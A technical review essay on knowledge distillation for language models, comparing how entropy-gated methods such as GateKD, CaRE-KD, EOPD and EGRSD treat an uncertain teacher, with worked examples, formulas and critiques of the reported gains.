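As a filter for teacher errors, though, this gate works backwards. If a teacher gives the correct token a probability of only 0.02, like the wrong teacher in the earlier sum, any student that gives it more than 2% counts as overconfident, so the gate applies the teacher's signal at full strength and pushes the correct token's probability down. When the teacher gives the correct token a higher probability than the student does, the gate ignores the teacher. Calibration doesn't solve this, because a well-calibrated teacher is still wrong on 3% of the tokens it rates at 97%. Dongkyu Lee and colleagues themselves warn that a student is likely to learn its teacher's misinformation, and suggest adding a fact-checking system.

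Their gate also needs a correct token at every position, which a teacher's rationale lacks. That may be why GateKD relies on entropy.

### GateKD's scores and its baseline

Sermsri and Panboonyuen compare GateKD with Mentor-KD, which adds a mid-sized mentor's rationales and soft labels to the teacher's filtered rationales. On logical reasoning, GateKD raises the T5 student from 72.9% to 80.8% and the Flan-T5 student from 76.4% to 83.7%. These gains of 7.9 and 7.3 points are the largest in the table, although the project page's headline figure is 4.9.

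Mentor-KD's own paper gives higher scores for the same two models. The next table compares them with GateKD's, in per cent. I assume that "logical" means the ball-swapping task, which the project page names as the source of the gain, and that "symbolic" means joining last letters.

| Task and student | Mentor-KD, original paper | Mentor-KD, GateKD's table | GateKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball swapping, T5 | 79.6 | 72.9 | 80.8 |
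| Ball swapping, Flan-T5 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| Last letters, T5 | 56.7 | 55.2 | 60.1 |
| Last letters, Flan-T5 | 58.7 | 58.1 | 62.5 |
| StrategyQA, T5 | 57.9 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| StrategyQA, Flan-T5 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 56.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, T5 | 45.4 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, Flan-T5 | 49.0 | 60.4 | 63.2 |

GateKD's gains on ball swapping shrink to about one point when measured against the original scores. Lee and colleagues tested on 225 puzzles, so one point is two or three puzzles, and a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.7 points from the choice of puzzles alone. On StrategyQA, GateKD's students do worse than Mentor-KD's did in the original paper. They score about the same as that paper's plain baseline, which was trained only on GPT-3.5's filtered rationales and scored 55.6% and 55.9%.

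The setups probably differ. A single run on 225 puzzles can't score 83.7%, because 188 right answers give 83.6% and 189 give 84.0%. GateKD's figures must be averages over several runs or come from another test set. On CommonsenseQA, the Mentor-KD baseline in GateKD's table scores 11 to 13 points above the original, so its low scores elsewhere don't reflect a generally weaker version of Mentor-KD.

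The baseline on ball swapping could be lower even if the comparison is fair. Lee and colleagues reported the training epoch that did best on the test set, and a stricter choice of epoch would lower the score. A smaller training set could also produce a score near the 76.4% in GateKD's table, since their Flan-T5 student scored 82.2% with 80% of the usual training set and 67.1% with 40%. But the same student also scored 82.2% without the mentor's soft labels, one of Mentor-KD's two main components, so whatever lowered the baseline had a larger effect than removing them.

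If Sermsri and Panboonyuen ran both methods under identical conditions, their gain of seven or eight points is real for those conditions, but the project page doesn't give the settings needed to confirm that they did. The evidence is strongest on the last-letter task, where the two versions of the baseline differ by at most 1.5 points and GateKD beats the original by 3.4 and 3.8 points. Even those gains amount to only five or six of the 150 questions in Mentor-KD's test set.

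### Whether the gate caused the gains

Even if GateKD reliably beat Mentor-KD, the gate might not be the reason, because GateKD also transfers hidden states and attention, which Mentor-KD doesn't. Chen and colleagues tested two similar additions separately on a 2-billion-parameter student that answers questions about images. With plain distillation, the student averaged 74.8% over three tests. Adding an entropy gate on the soft labels raised the average to 76.2%. Without the gate, training the student to match the relations among the teacher's internal representations of an image raised it from 74.8% to 76.8%. Transferring internal structure can therefore help at least as much as gating, though this student was 25 times as large as T5-small and did a different kind of task.

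Sermsri and Panboonyuen report clear performance drops when they remove any gating component, but their pages give no figures. Their description is also ambiguous about what they removed. Removing "gated hidden-state evolution" might mean dropping the whole hidden-state loss, which would remove a source of information for the student as well as a gate. A test of the gate itself would keep all three losses and set the confidence to 1 throughout.

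A second control would use a constant weight equal to the gate's average, since any weight below 1 also reduces the teacher's overall influence. *Label Smoothing in Disguise?* (2026) describes a similar comparison for text generation in Bangla, with students trained with no teacher, with a constant weight on the teacher, or with a gate that opens as the probability of the teacher's top choice rises. For the large-language-model students, the gate is half open at the teacher's median confidence, so its weight varies across ordinary tokens.

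The comparison with no teacher matters because distillation works partly as simple regularisation. Label smoothing, for instance, regularises without a teacher by moving a little probability from the correct token to all the others. In Dongkyu Lee and colleagues' German-to-English experiments, it raised BLEU from 35.96 to 36.82. A published method that distils from a same-sized teacher without their gate reached only 36.35.

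### Accuracy and hallucination transfer

GateKD's stated purpose is to reduce the transfer of hallucinations, but the results on the project page are all accuracy scores. The page also briefly describes examples, such as a gate that "prevents propagation of early reasoning errors", but doesn't count such errors. A student can become more accurate by learning more of what the teacher got right while still copying just as many of the teacher's mistakes.

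Measuring the transfer would require collecting questions that the teacher answers wrongly and counting how often students trained with and without the gate give the same wrong answer. The comparison without the gate is essential because some wrong answers will match by chance. In a puzzle with three options, two models that err independently choose the same wrong option half the time when both are wrong. Free-text rationales would also require comparing the individual steps.

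It would also help to know whether GateKD's confidence is lower when the teacher is wrong. *BioKD* (2026) checks this for its own gate on a different task, recognising emotions in video with a teacher that reads physiological signals. It groups training samples by whether the teacher and an undistilled student were right, then compares the gate's average weight across the groups. It also looks separately at overconfident errors, meaning wrong predictions with a confidence above 0.85. For GateKD, one could compare $C(x)$ with the share of a teacher's sampled answers that pass a checker, which *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) uses in place of the teacher's own confidence.

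Accuracy gains alone are especially weak evidence that a gate removed errors, because the opposite rule also produces them. Su et al., in *EA-KD*, give more weight to high-entropy samples and report consistent improvements in image classification, object detection and language-model distillation.

### What the covariance identity proves

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for gating. They give each of $N$ tokens a gate value $g_i$ and a distillation loss $L_i$, then divide the gate values by their sum to get weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Their theorem states that

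$$\sum_i w_i L_i = \bar{L} + N\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, L)$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the ordinary average loss. The proof takes one line. A covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, and the weights average $1/N$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(w, L) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i L_i - \frac{1}{N}\bar{L}$. Multiplying by $N$ and rearranging gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the teacher is confident about one token, with a gate value of 1 and a loss of 0.2, and unsure about another, with a gate value of 0.5 and a loss of 0.8. Dividing each gate value by their sum gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so the gated loss is 0.4, while the unweighted average is 0.5. The difference of −0.1 is the covariance between the weights and the losses, −0.05, multiplied by the number of tokens.

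When uncertain tokens tend to have high losses, the covariance is normally negative and the gated loss falls below the average. (A positive correlation between entropy and loss doesn't guarantee this because the gate is nonlinear, but Chen and colleagues' gate is close to linear over the usual range.) The identity therefore proves that the gate shifts weight away from tokens that are both uncertain and high in loss, but not that the teacher is wrong about them. $L_i$ measures how far the student is from the teacher, and a large gap may mark a token where the student has the most to learn. In the example, the teacher could be wrong about either token without changing any of the numbers.

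A lower loss also doesn't by itself show that the student has learned anything, because the gate's reweighting lowers the loss before any learning happens. GateKD's formula, as printed on the project page, doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, so the same algebra gives an average loss of $\bar{C}\bar{L} + \mathrm{Cov}(C, L)$. The average confidence, $\bar{C}$, reduces the teacher's overall influence, and a constant weight would control for that reduction.

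Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that uncertain tokens are often wrong. They measured the entropy of a 13-billion-parameter teacher on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found a correlation of 0.484 between entropy and error. When they sorted the questions into ten groups by entropy, a straight line explained 90% of the variation in the groups' error rates. The second figure looks much stronger because averaging within groups hides individual exceptions. For single questions, entropy accounts for only about 23% of the variation in whether the teacher is right. If entropy followed a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, the correlation would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.8, which is useful but leaves many confident errors. Short multiple-choice answers are also an easier case than the steps of a long rationale.

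Chen and colleagues also cite Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate that rises with uncertainty. It sets no maximum when uncertainty is low, so it can't rule out confident errors. It also concerns how uncertain the right answer is given the evidence, which a model's own entropy reflects only if the model is well calibrated. *I-SDPO* (2026), which uses similar entropy weights, acknowledges that they "cannot correct a confidently biased teacher".

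After comparing gate shapes, Chen and colleagues conclude that a hard entropy threshold discarded partly informative tokens along with unreliable ones. With that threshold, the 2-billion-parameter student averaged 72.3%, compared with 74.8% with no gate and 72.7% before distillation. The soft gate, which kept some weight on every token, reached 76.2%, and a steeper version of it did worse.

The covariance identity holds for any weights that add up to 1, so it can't determine how much weight such tokens should get. The theorem remains true if the weights rise with entropy, which is closer to the rule that Su et al. use, but the covariance in the two-token example then becomes positive and the gated loss rises to 0.6.

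## Opposite ways of treating an uncertain teacher

GateKD gives an uncertain teacher less influence, while the rule that Su et al. use gives it more. The choice matters because much of the teacher's potential effect on the student is at tokens where the teacher is uncertain. *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and found most of the large gaps between them where the teacher's entropy was high. Researchers have treated these tokens in several ways, some directly opposed, and report gains for all of them.

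### CaRE-KD's token gate

Sengupta and colleagues first distilled a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student on the instruction dataset Dolly to measure how much the teacher's supervision helped. The median improvement was 4% where the teacher was confident but only 0.5% where it was uncertain. Because the second median is so close to zero, the teacher's supervision could have harmed the student on almost half of the uncertain examples.

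Their method, CaRE-KD, combines a gate on each token with a rule for skipping whole updates. The gate $g$ mixes the two directions of KL divergence:

$$L = g\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + (1-g)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The hard gate sets $g$ to 1 or 0, so it trains the student with forward KL where the teacher is more confident and with reverse KL where the student is more confident.

In the earlier example of a sum, the teacher is unsure between 12, 14 and 15, but this time the student is almost certain of 12.

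| | 12 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Student's probability | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Push from forward KL | −0.698 | +0.449 | +0.249 |
| Push from reverse KL | −0.014 | +0.007 | +0.007 |

CaRE-KD uses reverse KL here, so it barely moves the student. *ReTaCo* (2026) points out that the reverse-KL gradient on an option vanishes as the student's probability for it approaches zero, but the forward-KL gradient doesn't. The gate therefore keeps an uncertain teacher from changing the student's correct answer if the answer is 12, but it also preserves the student's mistake if the answer is 14.

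The soft version, $\sigma(c(p) - c(q) - m)$, hardly works as a gate because it stays close to a fixed, equal mixture of the two directions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a one-nat difference in entropy changes the confidence gap by only 0.09. With $m = 0.05$, the margin that worked best, $g$ is 0.46 when the teacher's entropy is one nat above the student's and 0.51 when it is one nat below. Sengupta and colleagues found the soft gate slightly more robust across settings, but the hard gate reached the highest scores.

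### Skipping updates by dropout

Because entropy from a single pass can't tell ambiguity from ignorance, Sengupta and colleagues run each model several times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network (here 10%) on each pass. Their score is called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. With $p^{(s)}$ for the prediction on pass $s$ of $S$, it is

$$\mathrm{BALD} = H\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p^{(s)}\Big) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H\big(p^{(s)}\big)$$

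or the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The table works it out for two passes and two possible answers, 12 and 14.

| Probability of 12 on each pass | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both passes assign the answers equal probability, as they might for two synonyms. In the second, each pass gives a different answer with certainty, which suggests that the model has no stable knowledge. Single-pass entropy would flag the first case and miss the second. In the third row, the model gives the same answer every time, so its BALD score is zero whether or not the answer is right. BALD can therefore detect unstable errors, but it misses systematic ones, as entropy does.

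The skipping rule, Revival, averages BALD over a whole sequence. It skips the update when the teacher's score is above a chosen quantile of the teacher's past scores and the student's score is below the same quantile of its own. Because each model is compared with its own history, the rule can apply even when the teacher's score is lower than the student's. If the two scores were independent and their distributions didn't change, a threshold at quantile $\tau$ would skip $\tau(1-\tau)$ of updates, at most a quarter. In practice, the share of updates skipped rose during training towards its target, and targets of roughly 50% to 70% worked best. The share probably rose above a quarter because the student's scores fall as it learns, so nearly every sequence meets the student's condition and skipping depends on the teacher's score.

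Sengupta and colleagues take the high skip rates as a sign that much of the teacher's supervision is unreliable. But skipping updates also means less training, and the smaller students trained on Dolly for up to 20 epochs, so some of the benefit may come from less overfitting. Skipping the same number of updates at random would distinguish between the two explanations, but their ablations don't include that test.

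The researchers checked whether Revival finds the teacher's errors. GPT-5-Mini graded the OpenLLaMA teacher's answers for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 25.2 where the rule fired and 28.6 where it didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.06$). A second comparison gave $p = 0.26$, and the researchers don't claim that Revival selects less factual text. Both averages fall in the range that the grading instructions define as largely incorrect, so skipping either group would leave many errors in the other.

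Three extra dropout passes lengthened training by 42% on Dolly, 148% on mathematics and 170% on code. Sengupta and colleagues offer single-pass entropy as a faster substitute. They prove that it approximates BALD if every dropout pass is nearly certain and the ordinary pass matches their average. But if the ordinary pass is also nearly certain, its entropy is near zero however much the dropout passes disagree. All the published results use the full BALD score.

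### "Never bad" rather than "always best"

In the mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math student learned from the 7-billion-parameter version. With CaRE-KD, the student solved 73.9% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 72.2% for the best baseline and 69.9% before distillation. The 1.7-point gain over the best baseline equals about 22 of the 1,319 questions. On CollegeMath, which is drawn from undergraduate textbooks, the corresponding scores were 46.1%, 44.3% and 37.1%.

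The researchers measured instruction following with ROUGE-L, which scores how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and with factuality grades from GPT-5-Mini. The table gives averages over four tests for students that trained on their own text. Each pair of scores lists CaRE-KD first and the best baseline for that measure second.

| Teacher and student | ROUGE-L | Factuality |
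|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B to 0.1B | 19.6 / 19.3 | 21.0 / 19.5 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B to 0.8B | 18.1 / 17.9 | 19.1 / 16.9 |
| OPT, 2.7B to 125M | 19.3 / 19.0 | 18.5 / 20.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9B to 2B | 17.1 / 16.8 | 21.6 / 21.1 |
| OpenLLaMA, 7B to 3B | 26.2 / 26.4 | 33.8 / 35.3 |

Sengupta and colleagues describe CaRE-KD as "never bad" rather than "always best". Its average ROUGE-L is at most 0.2 points below the best method's on any of these pairs, while forward KL trails by up to 4.1 points and reverse KL by up to 3.0. The description fits the factuality scores less well, since CaRE-KD trails by 1.7 points on OPT and 1.5 on OpenLLaMA. It also fails for the 125-million-parameter OPT student when training uses reference answers instead of the student's own text. In that setting, CaRE-KD averaged 18.5 in ROUGE-L, below three of the four baselines, the best of which scored 19.4.

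The diagnostic experiment used the same OpenLLaMA pair, so the models that showed the problem gained nothing from CaRE-KD. The researchers suggest that a fairly strong teacher and a student nearly half its size leave little unreliable supervision to filter. They recommend CaRE-KD for weak teachers and much smaller students, and the GPT-2 results support that.

Revival may matter more than the token gate. It added 0.5 to 2.9 points to CaRE-KD's average ROUGE-L on the five pairs. The researchers list the same scores under two names, once as the token loss and once as the full method. If the scores belong to the full method, and the baselines ran without Revival, the token gate alone did worse on all five pairs than skewed reverse KL, a fixed loss that compares the student with a blend of the teacher and student.

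CaRE-KD also made its student very confident. On Dolly, the small GPT-2 student gave its predictions an average probability of 0.79, but they matched the reference token less than half the time. Its calibration error was 0.34, the highest of the methods compared, while forward KL's was 0.22. Sengupta and colleagues object that scoring against a single reference penalises any sharp model, since other tokens may be acceptable. Still, one would expect reverse KL to sharpen a student. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that reverse KL lowered the student's entropy with every teacher tested, while forward KL raised it.

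### Adding the teacher's alternatives

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues treat that loss of entropy as the problem. They distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student using the standard on-policy method, which uses reverse KL. On AIME problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 6.8% of the student's. They argue that a solution can often continue in several valid ways at such tokens, and that the student has learned only some of those ways.

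Their method, EOPD, keeps the reverse-KL loss everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain:

$$L_t = L_t^{\text{reverse}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[H(p_t) > 0.8]\;\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 1. The forward term covers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, which saves memory and leaves out unlikely tokens. An even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69, which is too low to activate the extra term, but the unsure teacher in the sum example has an entropy of 1.07. EOPD would therefore add the strong forward-KL push towards 14 and away from 12, the same push that CaRE-KD withholds.

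Jin and colleagues also argue that reverse KL gives unstable signals when the teacher is uncertain. In a simulation with 80 options and no language model, the student's top choice changed about 84 times under an uncertain teacher and 7 times under a confident one. Some of this instability was harmless because the uncertain teacher's leading options were nearly tied, each about 1.2 times as likely as the next.

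The main experiments compared EOPD with the standard method on six mathematics tests. Each student answered every question eight times. The table gives averages, in per cent, calculated from the published scores.

| Student | Average accuracy, standard → EOPD | At least one of eight correct, standard → EOPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19.8 → 20.9 | 36.6 → 37.9 |
| 1.7B | 30.2 → 31.2 | 48.3 → 50.7 |
| 4B | 41.5 → 43.3 | 56.7 → 61.8 |

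The gains are larger when only one of eight attempts has to succeed, as expected if the students explore more varied solutions. The smallest student gained least on this measure. The 4-billion-parameter student gained most, but its size may not be the only reason, because it also trained on harder problems than the other two.

The researchers tested whether entropy was a good guide by adding forward KL in different places while training the 1.7-billion-parameter student. These averages cover four of the six tests.

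| Where they added forward KL | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| A random 20% of tokens | 29.4 | 46.4 |
| Every token | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Tokens with high teacher entropy | 31.7 | 50.7 |

Adding forward KL everywhere preserved as much variety as the gate did, so the gate's advantage is in average accuracy (and in memory use). That accuracy advantage is only 1.5 points, and the scores seem noisy. The random condition, which lies between adding forward KL nowhere and adding it everywhere, scored below both. Changing the number of teacher tokens from 16 to 8 or 128 also lowered average accuracy, to 30.4% and 29.4%, although 16 tokens already hold most of the probability. Some of the gain may therefore come from a lucky choice of settings. It is unlikely that all of it does, because accuracy improved at all three sizes and in a separate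 experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student.

The best evidence that a student can still learn from an uncertain teacher comes from comparing EOPD with an entropy bonus, which rewards the student for spreading its probability across tokens, regardless of which ones. The bonus kept the student's entropy about as high as EOPD did, but average accuracy on the same four tests was 30.2%. The teacher's alternatives were apparently better than those the student kept by itself. Jin and colleagues say that high-entropy tokens are "not merely noise", but they didn't check how often the teacher's alternatives were wrong. *SPOT* (2026) criticises EOPD for using a single entropy value to decide where to act and the teacher's uncalibrated probabilities to decide what to teach.

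### Weighting by difficulty or agreement

EA-KD, the method of Su et al., treats high entropy as a sign of a valuable example. It multiplies the distillation loss for each example by

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,H_T\left(1 + \frac{H_S}{H_{\max}}\right)$$

where $H_T$ and $H_S$ are the teacher's and student's entropies and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy. An example gets the most weight when both models are unsure. If the teacher is certain, the weight is near zero whatever the student predicts.

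The argument for giving uncertain examples more weight considers a student that assigns equal probability to 100 classes. Its forward KL from a teacher that is certain of one class is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, but its forward KL from a teacher that also assigns equal probability to every class is zero. Easy examples therefore dominate ordinary distillation, and the entropy weight restores some balance. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, one student's accuracy rose from 73.33% to 75.14% when the weight was the teacher's entropy alone, and to 75.46% with the full formula. When Su et al. reversed the weights so that uncertain examples counted less, which is closer to GateKD's rule, accuracy fell to 72.73%. The two weightings also change the teacher's total influence by different amounts, which may explain part of the gap. Image classifiers can also train on the correct labels,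 which limits the harm from an uncertain teacher's mistakes.

*EGAD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives tokens on which the teacher is uncertain less weight in the first half of training and more in the second. If $H$ is the teacher's entropy on a token, the token's weight is $\sigma(1-H)$ in the first half and $\sigma(H)$ in the second. A token with an entropy of 2 therefore counts about a third as much as one with zero entropy at first (0.27 against 0.73), and nearly twice as much later (0.88 against 0.50). On uncertain tokens, the student also copies the teacher's hidden states and attention, which GateKD is meant to transfer only where the teacher is reliable.

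EGAD's third component raises the softmax temperature with entropy, using $T = 1 + 4\sigma(H)$, to keep confident predictions sharp. But entropy is never negative, so $\sigma(H)$ is at least 0.5, and even a token predicted with complete certainty gets a temperature of 3. With a 13-billion-parameter OPT teacher and a 2.7-billion-parameter student, the full method averaged 26.4 in ROUGE-L over five tests, compared with 22.4 for plain distillation and 24.2 for EA-KD. Without the change of weights, it averaged 25.4. Hao Zhang and colleagues don't report training with either weighting throughout, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from the early caution, the later emphasis or the switch between them.

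Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SelecTKD*, return to the view that an uncertain teacher adds noise, but their gate never computes entropy. In the simpler version, a token gets full weight if the student's top choice is among the teacher's five most likely tokens, and a weight of 0.01 if it isn't. The other version draws five tokens from the student and accepts each with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. The chance that one draw passes is $\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$, the overlap between the two distributions, so at least one of the five passes with probability

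$$1 - \Big(1 - \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)\Big)^5$$

This rule measures agreement between the teacher and the student. In the earlier sum, the teacher gave the wrong answer, 12, a probability of 0.97, and the student gave each answer one-third. Their overlap is 0.36, so the rule would give the error full weight about 90% of the time. The gate can also block a confident, correct teacher when the student's prediction is far off, which is when the student has most to learn.

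The gains are modest but consistent. Adding the gate to DistiLLM-2, a strong existing method, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 76.27% to 77.82% on GSM8K and from 35.58% to 36.89% on MATH. Huang and colleagues also found that different KL losses gave similar final results, and conclude that where training applies the loss matters more than which loss it uses. Jin and colleagues likewise found similar average accuracy with reverse KL alone (30.4%) and forward KL alone (30.0%). The direction of the KL loss affects the variety of a student's answers more than their average accuracy.

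### Why opposite rules can all report gains

| Method | Students | Treatment of high teacher entropy | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRE-KD | 0.1B to 3B | Reverse KL if the student is more confident; skips the update if only the teacher's dropout passes disagree unusually | Avoid noise |
| EOPD | 0.6B to 4B | Adds forward KL | Keep alternative solutions |
| EA-KD | Small GPT-2 and image models | More weight | Find informative examples |
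| EGAD | 0.8B to 8B | Less weight early, more weight later; higher temperature; copies internal states | Move from easy to hard |
| SelecTKD | 1.3B to 2B | No entropy rule; almost no weight if the student's choice is unlikely under the teacher | Avoid noise |

A token can have high entropy because the teacher could use several phrasings that mean the same thing, because it could start any of several valid solutions, or because it lacks the knowledge to predict what comes next. A rule can succeed by handling one of these cases well, if that case is common in the training data and handling it well raises the test score. EOPD had a capable mathematics teacher and a test that counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, which favours keeping several solutions open. CaRE-KD did best with GPT-2 XL, a weak teacher whose uncertainty more often reflects a lack of knowledge, and on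 tests that compare one answer with a reference.

The teacher's strength can't fully explain why opposite rules help, because both have worked with the same teacher, student and dataset. Su et al. also distilled GPT-2 XL into the smallest GPT-2 model on Dolly, giving uncertain examples more weight, and average ROUGE-L over five tests rose from 17.63 to 18.34. Sengupta and colleagues instead reduced the teacher's influence when it was uncertain, and their average over four tests rose from 17.0 with forward KL to 19.6. If the teacher's uncertain predictions were mostly wrong, giving them more weight should have lowered scores, and if they were mostly useful, reducing their influence should have done so. Part of each gain may come from something else the rule changed, such as the teacher's total influence or the number of updates.

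ROUGE-L measures only wording, so it can't settle the question. Accuracy on mathematics is a better measure of the student, but it doesn't identify which of the teacher's tokens were wrong. To identify them, researchers would have to continue the solution from each uncertain token and check the result. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) did this for models that learn from themselves and found that local uncertainty predicted reliability with an AUROC of at most 0.57.

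## An entropy gate on long reasoning, and a test of what entropy detects

In May 2026, two groups studied how far a teacher's entropy can guide the training of Qwen3-4B. One built a gate based on entropy, and the other tested whether entropy identifies bad supervision. In both studies, the students had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a copy of the student that had been shown the answer or a full solution. The results therefore apply only indirectly to a smaller student with a separate, larger teacher.

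### A model that teaches itself

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the method behind both studies, on-policy self-distillation. As in other on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and a frozen teacher scores every token. Here the teacher is a copy of the student whose prompt also contains a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student sees only the problem, and its attempts usually stop at 1,024 tokens. The loss is the average forward KL over the attempt:

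$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s$ is the reference solution and $y$ is the student's attempt of $n$ tokens.

One sample problem is to find the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The answer is 14. Suppose the student has written "6 × 2 + 2 =" and gives 14 a probability of 0.6. The teacher, which has the worked solution in its prompt, might give 14 a probability of 0.98. The push on that token's logit is then +0.38, even though teacher and student started with identical weights.

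The extra text in the prompt also changes the teacher's style. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between teacher and student was often larger on connecting words than on mathematical tokens, so they capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss. After 100 training steps, average accuracy on three competition tests rose from 37.1% to 42.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 61.2% to 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 61.8% to 63.4% for Qwen3-8B.

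Much of this gain may not depend on the solution in the teacher's prompt. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues switched it off for the student during training, left it on for the teacher, and tested the student with it on. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, used the same setup with the same three models. Average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. When they removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, accuracy still rose to 55.4%, about 70% of the gain. With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.9%.

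### The gate

Ke, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Self-Uncertainty in On-Policy Self-Distillation for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, call their method EGRSD, for entropy-guided reinforced self-distillation. It no longer lets the teacher decide whether a token should become more or less likely. A program checks the attempt's final answer instead. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores between 1 and 1.5, with more for shorter attempts. Comparing this score with the running average gives the attempt's advantage $A$, which is positive for better-than-usual attempts. Each token's update is then proportional to

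$$A \cdot w_t \cdot \omega_t$$

The factor $w_t$ depends on how the teacher rates the token the student wrote. If $A$ is positive, $w_t$ is the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's, and if $A$ is negative, it is the inverse. In both cases, EGRSD limits it to between 0.8 and 1.2. The factor $\omega_t$ is the entropy gate:

$$\omega_t = \mathrm{clip}(1 - \gamma \hat{H}_t,\; 0.1,\; 1)$$

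Here $\hat{H}_t$ is the teacher's entropy at the token divided by the highest entropy in the current batch, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the gate, and clip keeps the result between 0.1 and 1.

Suppose the teacher's entropy at a token is 2 nats and the highest in the batch is 4, so that $\hat{H}_t = 0.5$. The token's weight is 0.95 with $\gamma = 0.1$, 0.85 with $\gamma = 0.3$ (the value in the main runs), and 0.75 with $\gamma = 0.5$. The weight also depends on the rest of the batch. If another token raises the maximum to 8 nats, the first token's weight at $\gamma = 0.3$ rises from 0.85 to 0.925.

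Ke and colleagues set the minimum of 0.1 because Kim and colleagues had linked suppressed uncertainty to worse reasoning. But $1 - \gamma \hat{H}_t$ can't fall below $1 - \gamma$, which is 0.7 in the main runs, so the minimum had no effect there.

This design gives the teacher much less influence than ordinary distillation does. The teacher can strengthen or weaken a token's update by at most 20%, the gate can only shrink that adjustment, and neither can reverse the update. If an attempt reaches the right answer, every token in it becomes more likely, including those in wrong steps. Even if the teacher strongly disfavours a wrong step, the update is only reduced to 80% of its size. The answer check and the 20% limit therefore limit the damage from a confident teacher error, while the gate gives such an error nearly full weight.

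The answer check has its own weakness, because an attempt without a verifiable answer also scores 0. Training attempts stop at 1,024 tokens, while the trained 4-billion-parameter model averages about 11,000 tokens per answer on the tests. On hard problems, the check may often penalise sound reasoning that was cut off.

### Routine steps, branches and changes of strategy

Ke and colleagues distinguish three kinds of token by the teacher's entropy. A "lock" has low entropy, as in the middle of routine arithmetic. A "fork" has high entropy that stays high, because the solution could continue in several ways. A "pivot" has high entropy that soon drops, as when the model writes "Wait, but actually" and then settles on a new approach.

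The basic gate treats forks and pivots alike. A variant with lookahead replaces a token's entropy with the lowest entropy among that token and the next few. The table gives an invented example with a window of the next five tokens, $\gamma = 0.3$ and a batch maximum of 4 nats.

| Token | Entropy of the token and the next five | Basic weight | Weight with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
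| Fork | 2.0, 1.9, 2.2, 1.6, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Pivot | 2.0, 1.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

In a sample of 5.5 million tokens from solutions to test problems, half were locks, 20.9% were pivots and 2.1% were forks. The rest fell in between. Because pivots outnumber forks ten to one, the basic gate mostly weakens tokens that its designers would rather keep.

It is less clear that most pivots are changes of strategy. Half of all tokens have low entropy. If these were scattered at random, a window of five tokens would contain at least one about 97% of the time ($1 - 0.5^5$), so almost any uncertain token would count as a pivot. For example, a choice between "so" and "thus" before a predictable equation meets the definition as well as a new idea does.

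### How much the gate added

On six mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.59% before training, 66.61% after ungated self-distillation and 67.24% with EGRSD. The lookahead variant reached 67.14%. EGRSD's 0.63-point gain over ungated self-distillation comes almost entirely from AIME 2024, where the score rose by 3.4 points, or about one problem in 30. EGRSD also differs from ungated self-distillation in its answer check, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

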